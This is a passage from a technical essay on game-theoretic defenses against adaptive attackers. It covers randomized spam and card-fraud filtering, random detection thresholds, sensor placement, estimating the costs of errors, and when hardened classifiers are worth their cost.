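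A different kind of decay also lowers the defender's utility in this example. Suppose an attack keeps half its value after one step but a third after two, instead of a quarter. Attackers who prefer a then gain more by sending c, and the defender's utility falls from 0.40 to 0.27. The threshold policy would do worse, at −0.08. This agrees with Vorobeychik's finding that his policy remained far better than the others, but not with his finding that the error had almost no effect. His simulated spammers may have needed only small changes, which could explain the difference. The two formulas can give similar values after one or two changes, but after ten, an attack whose value halves with each change keeps about 0.1% of it, while one that follows the polynomial in this example keeps 9%.

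In later work, Li and Vorobeychik also found that errors in the attacker model did little harm to their evasion-resistant classifiers, and Li and colleagues found the same for retraining when they assumed the wrong cost of evasion. Both papers come from the same research group, and the attackers were again simulated. A defender can also try to reduce the error. In *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) propose a way to infer an attacker's characteristics from an attack he has already made.

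The mail in Vorobeychik's experiments is about 20 years old. Methods for verifying a sender's domain were only just coming into use then, so filters had to rely more on the words in a message. Spammers can change words much more easily than they can fake a verified domain, so some attacks may well be harder to disguise today.

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments or those in the 2015 paper, or published an account of a company using the policy on live mail. But the idea has had some influence on research. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) cites the 2015 paper, and *Adversarial machine learning*, a 2018 textbook by Vorobeychik and Murat Kantarcioglu, has a section on the best way to randomize decisions based on a classifier.

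*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) applies a different method, reinforcement learning, to a similar problem. Its defender has more alerts than she can inspect and learns a randomized policy for choosing among them. The attacker has a limited budget for attacks and knows the policy, but not which alerts she will inspect this time. The defender has to estimate his budget, and in the paper's case studies her policy still worked well when the estimate was wrong.

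## Game models of detection, and when random blocking helps

The linear program gives a blocking probability for each input but doesn't show what those probabilities depend on. Some other game models do, because their solutions are simple enough to derive by hand.

### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio let the defender use any classifier. A visitor to her system is an attacker with a known probability, and otherwise a normal user whose behavior follows a known distribution. An attacker who chooses behavior v gets a reward R(v), and loses c if the defender detects him. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also incurs a loss for each false alarm.

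The attacker keeps his reward even when the defender detects him. This assumption fits a malicious phone app, which has already collected its users' data by the time the app store removes it. The cost c is then the income the attacker would have earned later. Dritsoula and colleagues said the assumption doesn't fit spam, because a spammer earns nothing from an email that the filter blocks.

The payoffs depend on the defender's choice only through π(v), the probability that she detects v, which corresponds to q(x) in Vorobeychik's formula. If an attacker is willing to use either of two behaviors, v and w, they must be worth the same to him:

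R(v) − c · π(v) = R(w) − c · π(w)

Rearranging this gives π(w) − π(v) = (R(w) − R(v)) / c, so the detection probability rises in proportion to the reward. The defender can produce this pattern by drawing a threshold at random and flagging every behavior whose reward reaches it. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender can do as well with these thresholds alone as with the full set of classifiers. With ten yes-or-no features, there are at most 1,025 thresholds to consider, compared with about 10^308 possible classifiers.

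The threshold applies to what the attacker would gain, but most classifiers score how closely an input resembles past attacks. A standard method like logistic regression adds up weighted features, so its boundary between the two classes is always linear in those features. If the threshold on the attacker's reward gives a boundary of a different shape, the method will be suboptimal however well the defender trains it.

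In one of their examples, each visitor can access a valuable server up to 100 times. Normal users access it 20 times on average. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. One visitor in five is an attacker, so there are four normal users for every attacker, and the defender would lose 560 by flagging all four.

To keep the attacker's gain down to g, the defender must detect i accesses with probability (i − g) / 120 when i exceeds g. Raising g by 1 increases her loss by 1 per attacker. But it also lowers the detection probability by 1/120 for every user above g, which reduces her loss by 560/120, or 4.67, times the share of normal users above g. She should raise g as long as that share is more than about 21%. About 26% of normal users make more than 22 accesses and 19% make more than 23, so the best g is 23. The table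 compares this policy with two fixed thresholds.

| Policy | Attacker's gain | Normal users flagged | Defender's loss per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone with 24 or more accesses | 23 | 18.9% | 128.9 |
| Flag everyone with 32 or more (best fixed threshold) | 31 | 0.3% | 32.8 |
| Flag i accesses with probability (i − 23) / 120 | 23 | 0.5% | 25.5 |

The first and last policies limit the attacker to the same gain, but the last flags far fewer normal users. Under it, someone who makes 24 accesses has only a 1 in 120 chance of setting off an alarm. That is enough to deter an attacker, because he gains only 1 from the 24th access and loses 120 if detected.

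If both sides choose at the same time, the attacker in equilibrium copies the pattern of normal users above 23 accesses, choosing each number about 4.67 times as often as a normal user does. At each of these numbers, the odds are 7 to 6 that the visitor is an attacker, and the defender gains nothing on average by flagging him or by letting him go.

Dritsoula and colleagues also used the model to ask whether a new sensor is worth buying. In their example, the defender starts measuring how many of a visitor's connections fail. This helps her most while attackers don't know about it. Once they find out and both sides adjust, she is still better off than before, but much of the benefit is gone.

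### Several types of attacker

Loiseau and Roussillon generalized this model in two ways. They let a caught attacker's payoff depend on the attack he used, so the new version can describe spam and bank fraud. They also assumed that the defender doesn't know which of several types of attacker she faces.

Suppose first that there is only one type. Let U^u(v) be the defender's loss if she misses v, and U^d(v) her gain if she catches it. The attacker's payoffs are the reverse, so he can expect:

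(1 − π(v)) · U^u(v) − π(v) · U^d(v) = U^u(v) − π(v) · (U^u(v) + U^d(v))

To hold him to a gain of g, the defender must make this no greater than g for every v. Solving for π(v) gives:

π(v) ≥ (U^u(v) − g) / (U^u(v) + U^d(v))

If the defender loses 100 when she misses an attack and gains 20 when she catches it, limiting the attacker's expected payoff to 40 requires a detection probability of (100 − 40)/(100 + 20), or 50%. Detecting the attack more often would only add false alarms, so she should use exactly this probability, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

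When there are several types, each has its own payoffs and limit, and the defender uses the highest probability that any type requires. The acceptance rule for messages a, b and c is a special case in which each preferred message defines a type and U^d is 0. A defender who faces four types chooses only four numbers, however many inputs there are. She still has to estimate what each type would gain from each input, which can be hard.

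The defender also doesn't need to know in advance how normal users behave. She can choose the limits that give the highest average utility on a sample of past inputs. In a simulation with four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features, which give 524,288 possible inputs, a sample of 100 was enough for a nearly optimal policy. This is a large improvement on programs that need a variable for every possible input.

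Another simulation had two types of attacker with opposite goals. When one type made up only 5% of attackers, it could use attacks that rewarded it more than when the two types were equally common. Blocking the rare type's preferred inputs causes just as many false alarms but prevents fewer attacks, so the defender lets more of those inputs through.

### Flagging card payments at random

Loiseau and Roussillon applied their method to 284,807 payments by European cardholders in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. The average payment was about 88 euros. They replaced each real fraud with a simulated fraudster who chooses the payment amount, A. The fraudster gains A if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank flags it. Flagging a valid payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount.

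With these payoffs, the formula becomes π(A) = 1 − g/A for payments above g, and the bank never flags smaller ones. The bank flagged a payment of 700 euros with a probability of about 90% when ℓ was 0.006 and about 10% when ℓ was 0.074. These figures imply g was about 70 euros in the first case and 630 in the second, and the other probabilities in the table follow from these values of g.

| Payment | Chance of a flag, ℓ = 0.006 | Chance of a flag, ℓ = 0.074 |
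|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | 0% | 0% |
| 140 euros | 50% | 0% |
| 700 euros | 90% | 10% |
| 7,000 euros | 99% | 91% |

When ℓ is 0.006, the fraudster can expect 70 euros from any payment of 70 euros or more. For example, a 70-euro payment always succeeds, while a 700-euro payment succeeds one time in ten.

The best g depends on how many valid payments are larger than g. If b is the share of payments that are fraudulent, raising g by 1 euro costs the bank b euros per payment and saves it (1 − b) · ℓ times the share of valid payments above g. The bank should therefore raise g until the share of valid payments above it falls to b / ((1 − b) · ℓ), which is 29% when ℓ is 0.006 and 2.3% when ℓ is 0.074. If ℓ is below about 0.0017, the bank should flag every payment.

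Loiseau and Roussillon presented these payoffs as an illustration, and a real bank would probably need different ones. When ℓ is 0.006, wrongly flagging a 100-euro payment costs 60 cents, whereas refusing a legitimate $100 purchase cost the bank $22 in Elkan's credit card example. The simulation also used only the amount of each payment, although the data included 28 other features that could help identify fraud.

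### Random thresholds on a ROC curve

A company that buys a finished detector may be able to change only its threshold. Lisý and colleagues modeled this as a game in which the defender and the attacker each choose a threshold. The attacker's choice is the threshold he plans to stay under, which limits how strong his attack can be. If the defender's threshold is lower than his, she detects the attack and he incurs a penalty.

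In their password-guessing example, an intruder who knows that the limit is ten login attempts a minute will make ten. Suppose the defender sets the limit at three 60% of the time and at ten the other 40%. The intruder gains 1 for each attempt per minute if he goes undetected and loses 2 if the defender detects him. Making ten attempts is then worth an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, while making three is worth 3 without risk, so he will make three.

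Lisý and colleagues also showed that the best policy can require infinitely many thresholds. In their example, thresholds run from 0 to 1, and the false positive rate at threshold t is 1 − t. The detection rate for static attackers is 100% up to t = 1/2 and then falls as 2(1 − t). The defender loses 1 for each false positive or missed static attack, so her combined loss from these errors is 1 − t up to t = 1/2 and t above it. She loses another 2 if an adaptive attack gets through. The adaptive attacker gains 1 + t from an undetected attack of strength t and loses 1 if she detects it.

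The defender does best to deter the adaptive attackers completely. Let D(t) be the probability that she detects an attack of strength t. The attack isn't worthwhile if:

(1 − D(t)) · (1 + t) − D(t) ≤ 0, or D(t) ≥ (1 + t) / (2 + t)

The required probability rises smoothly from 1/2 for the weakest attacks to 3/5 for attacks of strength 1/2. To match it exactly, the defender uses threshold 0 half the time and threshold 1/2 for 40% of the time, and spreads the remaining 10% over all the thresholds in between. With a finite set of thresholds, D(t) rises in steps, so she has to detect some attacks more often than necessary. She could always reduce this excess slightly by adding another threshold.

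| Thresholds used | Defender's expected cost |
|---|---|
| One (0, which flags everything) | 1.000 |
| Two (0 and 1/2) | 0.800 |
| Three (0, 1/4 and 1/2) | 0.789 |
| Infinitely many | 0.777 |

The second threshold provides about 90% of the possible saving, so a defender could reasonably stop there. Lisý and colleagues also found that two thresholds were enough for a substantial saving on a real detector's curve.

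Lisý and colleagues tested larger sets of thresholds on 34 ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. When the defender committed to her policy first, random thresholds reduced her costs by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, with an average of 15%. When both sides chose at the same time, the reduction was 0.5% to 14%, with an average of 9%. The fixed threshold already took adaptive attackers into account, so these reductions came from randomization alone. However, the researchers simulated the attackers and chose the costs themselves.

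Some of these policies would be hard to run. In one solution, the defender used the threshold with the lowest cost against static attackers 54% of the time, and a threshold with a false positive rate of almost 80% another 13.5% of the time. This led the attacker to cut the strength of his attacks by more than half. But the stricter threshold alone would raise alarms on about 11% of benign events overall, which could be far more than her analysts can investigate.

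The model also shows a limit of Provost and Fawcett's method, which chooses randomly between two thresholds to reach an operating point between them. The method gives the correct error rates for old attacks, but an adaptive attacker responds to the two thresholds themselves and may choose a stronger or weaker attack than he would against a single threshold with the same error rates. The method can therefore give the wrong losses for new attacks.

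### Choosing between two classifiers

Vorobeychik and Li reached a different conclusion about a defender who can choose at random between two classifiers for each input. In their basic model, she should either use each classifier half the time or always use the better one.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability of using the less accurate classifier |
| ε1, ε2 | Error rates of the less accurate and the more accurate classifier |
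| Δ | Share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree |
| β | Weight on making the policy hard to copy, from 0 to 1; accuracy has weight 1 − β |

An attacker who tries to copy the policy does best by copying whichever classifier the defender uses more often. He then mispredicts a share Δ · min(p, 1 − p) of her decisions. Her own error rate is p · ε1 + (1 − p) · ε2, so her objective is to maximize:

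β · Δ · min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β) · (p · ε1 + (1 − p) · ε2)

As p rises from 0 to 1/2, the objective changes at a constant rate, βΔ − (1 − β)(ε1 − ε2). When p passes 1/2, the attacker switches to copying the other classifier, and further increases make the policy less accurate and easier to copy. The best p is therefore 1/2 if βΔ is greater than (1 − β)(ε1 − ε2), and 0 if it is smaller.

Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 8% and 5% and disagree on 10% of inputs. The defender should use each half the time if β is above about 23%, and always use the better one if β is below that. At the boundary, any probability p of using the worse classifier, from 0 to 1/2, is equally good.

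The answer is all-or-nothing because the attacker decides only which classifier to copy, and he always switches at p = 1/2. In the other models, the objective also consists of straight segments, but the points where they meet depend on the payoffs. The attacker at the valuable server, for example, compares every possible number of accesses, and the defender can set a separate detection probability for each. With two classifiers, she chooses only one probability for all the inputs on which they disagree.

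The basic model measures the attacker's copying errors but not how much harm they prevent. Vorobeychik and Li therefore also modeled two kinds of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that gets past the classifier he copied. The attack always succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if she uses the other. The defender should then use each classifier half the time, whatever their error rates, which gives the attack a success probability of 1 − Δ/2. In the example, that is 95%, compared with 100% if she always uses the same classifier.

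This protection is weak because accurate classifiers agree on most inputs. Two classifiers can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so Δ can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two bad classifiers that often disagree could give more protection, but Vorobeychik and Li did not recommend choosing them, since most attacks are less precisely targeted. For indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs at once, they found that the defender should usually use only the better classifier. They placed spear phishing, which is aimed at particular people, closer to precisely targeted attacks and ordinary spam closer to indiscriminate ones.

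A defender can also randomize over more than two classifiers. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) let the defender draw her classifier's weights from a continuous distribution, while the attacker draws his changes from another. They reported a better tradeoff between detection and false alarms than existing robust classifiers achieved on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, even against some attacks that differed from those assumed in the design.

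### Simultaneous play and commitment

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the attacker's knowledge of the defense matters. The defender places sensors on the links of a network, with limits on her spending, her computing capacity and the probability of a false alarm. The attacker chooses one or more routes to valuable targets. He may choose at the same time as the defender, after seeing where the sensors are, or after learning only the probability of each placement.

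In the smallest example, two separate routes lead to different targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. If she misses an attack, she loses 1 and the attacker gains 3. If she catches it, she gains 1 and he loses 1. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the attacker uses whichever route has no sensor, and the defender would then move the sensor there. The table shows the result for each order of play.

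| What the attacker knows | Defender's best strategy | Attacker's response | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sensor is | Either route | Uses the other route | −1 | 3 |
| Only the probabilities | Each route half the time | Uses both routes | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing (both choose at once) | Each route half the time | Uses both routes | 0 | 2 |

Keeping the sensor's location secret raises the defender's utility by 1. Committing to the probabilities in advance doesn't help her here, since she does just as well when both sides choose at the same time.

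Commitment helped the defender in the inspection game in the first section and in the model by Lisý and colleagues, where a caught attacker pays a penalty that the defender doesn't gain. In the models by Dritsoula and colleagues and by Loiseau and Roussillon, the penalty goes to the defender. Those games are equivalent to zero-sum games, so the order of play doesn't affect the defender's payoff. Lin and colleagues also identified a weighted zero-sum case in which commitment makes no difference.

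Secrecy also makes the attacker's decision harder to compute. If he knows where the sensors are, he can find his best route with a shortest-path calculation like those in navigation software, but if he knows only the probabilities, the problem is NP-hard. The defender's problem is also NP-hard, so Lin and colleagues developed an approximate method. On networks small enough to solve exactly, it gave the defender a payoff that differed from the exact solution's by less than 0.5% on average. Lin and colleagues tested the method only in simulations.

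The sensor's location has to remain secret until the sensor is moved. If the attacker can find the sensor by sending someone ahead to test a route, and the sensor stays where it is, the defender's payoff falls back to −1.

### Attackers who keep trying

In the single-encounter games above, the attacker makes one attempt, but a spammer can make thousands. If the filter makes a new random decision each time and blocks each attempt with probability q, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − q^n.

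| Blocking probability, q | Chance of success in five attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 299 |

Repeated attempts can remove all the benefit of partial blocking. If attackers can send five copies of messages a, b or c, and only the first copy to get through counts, the policy that had a utility of 0.40 against a single attempt drops to −0.80, slightly worse than having no filter. The threshold policy still has a utility of 0.05, because it never accepts a or b.

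If the defender expects five copies, she can compensate by blocking more often. Blocking each copy of a with probability of about 0.94 and each copy of b with probability of about 0.87 gives attackers the same overall chances as before. Her utility is then about 0.14. Partial blocking is still better than the threshold policy, but it loses most of its advantage because legitimate senders usually send a message only once.

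Random blocking works better if each blocked attempt costs the attacker something, such as an account or an IP address. In Loiseau and Roussillon's formula, the defender can set g to 0, which requires:

π(v) ≥ U^u(v) / (U^u(v) + U^d(v))

Here U^u and U^d are also the attacker's gain from success and his loss from being caught. A single attempt then has an expected value of at most zero, and so does any number of attempts. If success is worth 40 euros and a blocked attempt costs the attacker 10, the defender has to block 80% of attempts. If a blocked attempt costs him 1 euro, she has to block 97.6%, and if it costs him nothing, she has to block them all.

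Lisý and colleagues varied the penalty for detection between 0.1 and 20, when the largest possible reward was 10. A higher penalty let the defender use her stricter threshold less often. Once the penalty reached 5, she could stop all attacks by using the strictest threshold often enough.

The defender can also make one random draw and keep the result. For example, a filter could use a secret key to compute the draw from a message's features, so that identical messages always get the same decision and sending b again would be pointless. However, the attacker could change a feature to get a new draw, and once he found a version the filter accepts, he could send it to everyone.

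Keeping one draw for each sender avoids this problem. Suppose the bank in the card example draws a number between 0 and 1 for each card and flags any payment for which π(A) is at least that number. With g at 70 euros, a fraudster who has one attempt can expect to gain 70 euros. If he can keep trying, he will start with the largest payment in the data, about 25,700 euros, and lower the amount until a payment goes through, which raises his expected gain to about 480 euros. If the bank made a new draw for every payment, he could repeat the largest payment until it went through, which would take about 367 attempts on average.

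The bank can do better still by blocking the card after the first flagged payment. The fraudster then needs another card to try again, so each attempt costs him the price of a stolen card. Blocking accounts gives an email provider less protection if attackers can open new ones for free.

People don't always take advantage of repeated attempts. In Ke and colleagues' experiment, reversing 10% of the filter's decisions at random lowered participants' scores, even though they had 20 attempts per email. If participants could resubmit the original email unchanged, with a new chance of reversal each time, sending it 20 times would have worked 88% of the time and earned the maximum score of 100. Participants may have relied on the filter's decisions to guide their edits, and the reversals made those decisions less informative. A program that resends the same message doesn't need that information,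 so the reversals would only help it.

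## Estimating the values, and what goes wrong when they are off

The policies so far require known values of G(x), V(x) and p(x). In practice the defender has to estimate them, often from little data, and some errors do much more harm than others.

### Pricing a blocked customer and a missed attack

To estimate G, a bank can add up what it loses when it refuses a genuine card payment. Suppose it loses a 2-euro fee on a 100-euro purchase. If two in five refused customers call to complain, and each call costs 5 euros to handle, that adds 2 euros. If 3% of refused customers stop using the card, and each would have brought in 300 euros over the following years, that adds 9 euros. G is then 13 euros, most of it from customers who leave. These figures are invented, but the total is of the same order as in Elkan's credit card example. Customers seldom explain why they left, so the bank could compare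 refused customers with similar ones whose payments only just passed.

Researchers who test mail filters have had to pick the values themselves. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) gave the defender 1 for each correct decision and subtracted 1 for each missed spam message and 2, 5 or 10 for each blocked legitimate email. These values give a V of 2 and a G of 3, 6 or 11, so the defender should block an email when the probability of spam exceeds 60%, 75% or 85%, respectively.

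An estimate of V based on ordinary mistakes can be far too low. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) conclude that when a bank makes a loan it should have refused, it could lose orders of magnitude more to a fraudster than to an ordinary borrower. The ordinary borrower may repay voluntarily or under a court order, but the fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

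In one documented case, attackers defrauded a government tax office in China that used face recognition to validate invoices. They stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfakes to pass the check, and obtained $77 million, presumably through many invoices. The value of a single invoice would be a poor estimate of V here, because attackers can repeat a successful trick until someone notices. If each successful attack takes 5,000 euros and the first typically leads to 20 more, V for the first is 105,000 euros, unless the defender already counts the later attacks separately.

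### Blocked messages leave no record

If a filter deletes a message, nobody finds out whether it was an attack. The defender therefore knows least about the kinds of message she blocks most, and her errors about them tend to last. If her estimate of p(x) is too high, she blocks x and gets no evidence of the mistake, whereas if it is too low, she accepts x and can discover the mistake from the attacks that get through.

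The defender can learn what blocked messages were by having analysts open them and record the results. If she has too few analysts, she can release a random share of the messages she would otherwise block, which partial blocking already does. Suppose 1,000 messages with features a arrive, 800 of them attacks, and the filter accepts a random quarter. She can then estimate p(a) from about 250 outcomes, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the filter accepted only 1%, she would have about ten outcomes and a standard error of 13 points.

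She also has to correct for the messages she didn't see. If equal numbers of a, b and c arrive, with attack probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05, 42% of all messages are attacks. If the filter accepts them with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, only 26% of accepted messages are attacks. Weighting each accepted message by 1 divided by its acceptance probability removes the bias, so each accepted a counts as four messages.

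Learning by releasing messages can be expensive. At the company with the fake invoices, releasing a message with a 1% chance of being an attack costs 400 euros on average, so inspecting it is almost certainly cheaper.

The defender can also misjudge accepted messages, since a successful attack may go unnoticed. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of decisions, which puts a probable upper limit on the share of attacks. If a check of n accepted messages finds no attacks, the defender can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3/n. A clean sample of 3,000 puts it below about 0.1%. But the cut-off for the fake invoices is 1 in 400,000, and showing that the share is below that would take 1.2 million checks, or twelve weeks of the company's mail.

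### Attack volume depends on the policy

In Vorobeychik's model, p(x) stays the same however strict the filter is. Real attackers can give up, or they can send more. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, worked out when an attack is worth making. Let R₊ be the attacker's gain from a success, R₋ his loss from a failure, and O the cost of preparing an attempt. He should attack only if:

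success rate > (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

If O is zero, this is the earlier rule for deterring repeated attempts. O adds a cost the attacker pays even when he succeeds.

Samsinger and colleagues expected the required success rate to be close to zero in practice, because attempts are cheap and few attackers are punished. A rational attacker then attacks as much as he can, and the share of inputs he can control matters most. The defender can change this by making attempts more expensive.

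In the example with messages a, b and c, the best policy against adaptive attackers limits those who prefer a to an expected gain of 0.5. If each attempt reduced an attacker's payoff by 0.6, these attackers would be deterred. The others would continue, but the defender's utility would rise from 0.40 to 0.80.

Attackers may instead respond to a stricter filter by sending more messages. Suppose a gang wants ten successes a week, and the filter raises its blocking rate from 50% to 75%. The gang can send 40 messages instead of 20, and ten will still get through on average. The stricter filter then blocks more benign mail without reducing losses. The defender can compare the number of attempts before and after a policy change, but attacks also rise and fall for other reasons.

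### What an error costs

When V = 2, the defender's best policy accepts messages a, b and c with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This policy gains 1.30 in benign value and loses 0.45 V to attacks, so its utility is 1.30 − 0.45 V. The table shows what happens if the defender uses this policy but the true V is not 2.

| True V | Utility of the policy chosen for V = 2 | Best possible utility | Utility lost through the error |
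|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −3.20 | 0 | 3.20 |

The policy is the best choice when V is between about 0.9 and 2.9, so a moderate error in estimating V may do no harm. It breaks even at about 2.9, and above that the defender should block everything. A large underestimate can do more harm than a large overestimate. If she assumes that V is 4 when it is really 2, she closes the service and gives up 0.40, but if she assumes 2 when it is much higher, there is no limit to what she can lose.

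When the defender is unsure of V, she should use her average estimate instead of the most likely value, as with an uncertain base rate. Suppose V has an 80% chance of being 1 and a 20% chance of being 11. The average is 3, so she should block everything, even though the policy has an 80% chance of earning 0.85. Finding out the true V before choosing would be worth 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68.

Errors in p matter most for the messages that the filter usually accepts. Under this policy, each extra percentage point in p(c) lowers utility by 0.03, compared with 0.0075 for p(a). If p(c) were 0.15 instead of 0.05, utility would fall from 0.40 to 0.10. The loss from overestimating p(a) is less visible. If p(a) were really 0.1, the defender should accept every a, and she would lose about 0.53 in utility by continuing to block most of them.

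Averages are less reliable for estimates about the attacker. In the example, an attack keeps half of its value after each step in a disguise. Suppose the true share is equally likely to be a quarter or three-quarters, which still averages a half. The policy's utility is 0.40 in the first case and −0.30 in the second, for an average of 0.05. Attackers gain much more when the share is high than they lose when it is low, so the defender has to calculate the utility for each possibility separately.

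### Treating the attacker's values as uncertain

Adversarial risk analysis does this. It advises one side of a conflict and treats the other side's decisions as random, with probabilities that come from a model of what the opponent might want and believe. Naveiro and colleagues applied it to filters in a method they call ACRA. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on mail that attackers have not altered, to estimate the base rate and how common each kind of message is among attacks and among benign mail.
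2. When a message x′ arrives, list the original messages x that an attacker could have turned into it, including x′ itself.
3. For each original, draw the attacker's gain, his costs, his attitude to risk and his expected chance of detection from probability distributions. Find his best change under those values and repeat, 1,000 times in their experiments. The share of draws in which he produces x′ is the estimate of P(x→x′).
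4. Add up the ways in which an attack could have become x′, and choose the decision with the higher expected utility.

With b for the base rate, the filter should block x′ when:

b · V · Σ over x of P(x→x′) · P(x | attack) > (1 − b) · G · P(x′ | benign)

Suppose half of all messages are attacks, and a message contains the words "invoice" and "meeting". Both words appear in 1% of benign mail but only 0.1% of unaltered attacks, so an ordinary classifier gives the message a 9% chance of being an attack. However, 3% of unaltered attacks contain "invoice" without "meeting". If their senders would add "meeting" in 40% of the draws, they contribute 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012 to the share of attacks that arrive with both words. If the attackers who started with both words would leave them unchanged half the time, they contribute another 0.0005. The chance of an attack is then 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.01), or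 56%.

The attacker's estimate of his chance of detection is the hardest input to model. It depends on what he thinks the defender believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stopped this regress early by starting from the classifier's probability that a message is spam and adding random variation.

A test of ACRA used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, each represented by the presence or absence of 54 words. The simulated spammer knew how likely the filter was to catch each version of his message. When he could add one word, naive Bayes missed 50% of spam and ACRA missed 18%. ACRA blocked 1.9% of legitimate email. The published table says naive Bayes blocked 68% of it, but the 76% accuracy reported for naive Bayes implies that this is a misprint for 6.8%.

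The next table shows the results when the spammer could add two words. The other two datasets are the Enron email and the linguistics mailing list. The ACRA figures come from a faster version that samples half of the possible originals.

| Dataset | Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate email blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54-word dataset | Naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| | ACRA | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
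| Enron | Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| | ACRA | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Linguistics list | Naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| | ACRA | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

Adding two words was enough to get all the spam past naive Bayes in two of the datasets. On those, the filter was worse than having none, since it blocked legitimate email and caught no spam.

In the one-word tests, ACRA even did better on altered spam than naive Bayes did on unaltered spam. Part of the reason is that ACRA models spammers as adding a word whenever doing so helps them, so it treats a message that looks like unaltered spam as less suspicious and blocks fewer legitimate emails. This could also make it miss more spam from static attackers, who don't alter their messages. Naveiro and colleagues suggested extending the method to include attackers who don't choose strategically, but their tests included none.

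The tests also involved little uncertainty about some of the attacker's values. The defender's distribution for the spammer's gain had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the true gain was 5. In a separate test, Naveiro and colleagues varied the spammer's beliefs about detection around the values the defender assumed. When the variation was small, ACRA did about as well as a game-theoretic filter that treated those values as exact. When it was large, ACRA did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. These results support allowing for uncertainty around a roughly correct guess, but a defender whose guess is badly wrong may not do as well.

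ACRA is also slow because it runs a separate simulation for every original that each incoming message could have come from. Sampling half of the originals made it about twice as fast in a typical case and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5% in the one-word test. Sampling a tenth lowered accuracy to 84.1%.

### When a defense costs more than it saves

A classifier that resists disguised attacks usually makes more mistakes on benign inputs. Samsinger and colleagues used a game to study when the added resistance is worth the extra mistakes. The defender chooses between an ordinary model and a hardened one, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. Both sides have fixed costs, such as collecting data or studying the target, and running costs for each input.

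The fixed costs don't affect either side's choice in the game, because both pay them whatever they do. A real attacker could avoid them by leaving the target alone. If preparation costs him 5,000 euros and each attempt then earns an average of 50 cents, he needs more than 10,000 attempts to make a profit, so a small company may not be worth attacking.

If the two models cost the same to run, and all errors are equally bad, the hardened model pays only when:

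share of inputs that are attacks > Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

Here Δacc is the accuracy that the hardened model loses on benign inputs, and Δrob is the accuracy it gains on attacks. In one experiment, researchers hardened an image classifier by training it on deliberately altered pictures, which reduced its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. Samsinger and colleagues calculated that the hardened model was the better choice only if more than about 17% of inputs were attacks. For another hardened model, the threshold was about 10%. They thought an attacker might realistically control as little as 1% of inputs, in which case the defender should keep the ordinary model even if the attacker always attacks.

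Running costs can raise the break-even point further, because some defenses classify many slightly altered copies of each input. If a correct decision is worth 1 euro more than a wrong one, and the hardened model costs 5 cents more per input, the break-even share in the first example rises from 17% to 28%.

If attacking is worthwhile against the ordinary model but not against the hardened one, both sides may choose at random. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time against the ordinary model and 40% against the hardened one, and the attacker needs a 50% success rate to break even. In equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary model 20% of the time, and the attacker attacks just often enough to make the defender indifferent between the two models. Samsinger and colleagues doubted that this would happen in practice, because a small change by either side gives the other a reason to stop choosing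 at random.

Raff and colleagues also concluded that most companies shouldn't build hardened models. They assumed that every attack fools the ordinary model and that a hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, which favors hardening. Even so, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate on benign inputs, 1% of inputs are attacks, and all errors are equally bad, a hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to match it overall. Training the hardened model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

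Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally bad. The table uses the figures for the first image classifier without making that assumption. V/G is how many times worse an error on an attack is than an error on a benign input.

| V/G | Break-even share of attacks, with the measured resistance | Break-even share if the hardened model did as well on attacks as on other inputs |
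|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.09% |

If V is 10 times G and 1% of inputs are attacks, the defender should use the hardened model under Raff and colleagues' assumptions, but not with the measured resistance. If V is 100 times G, she should use it in both cases. The advice against hardening is therefore much weaker for bank fraud than for an application that sorts holiday photographs.

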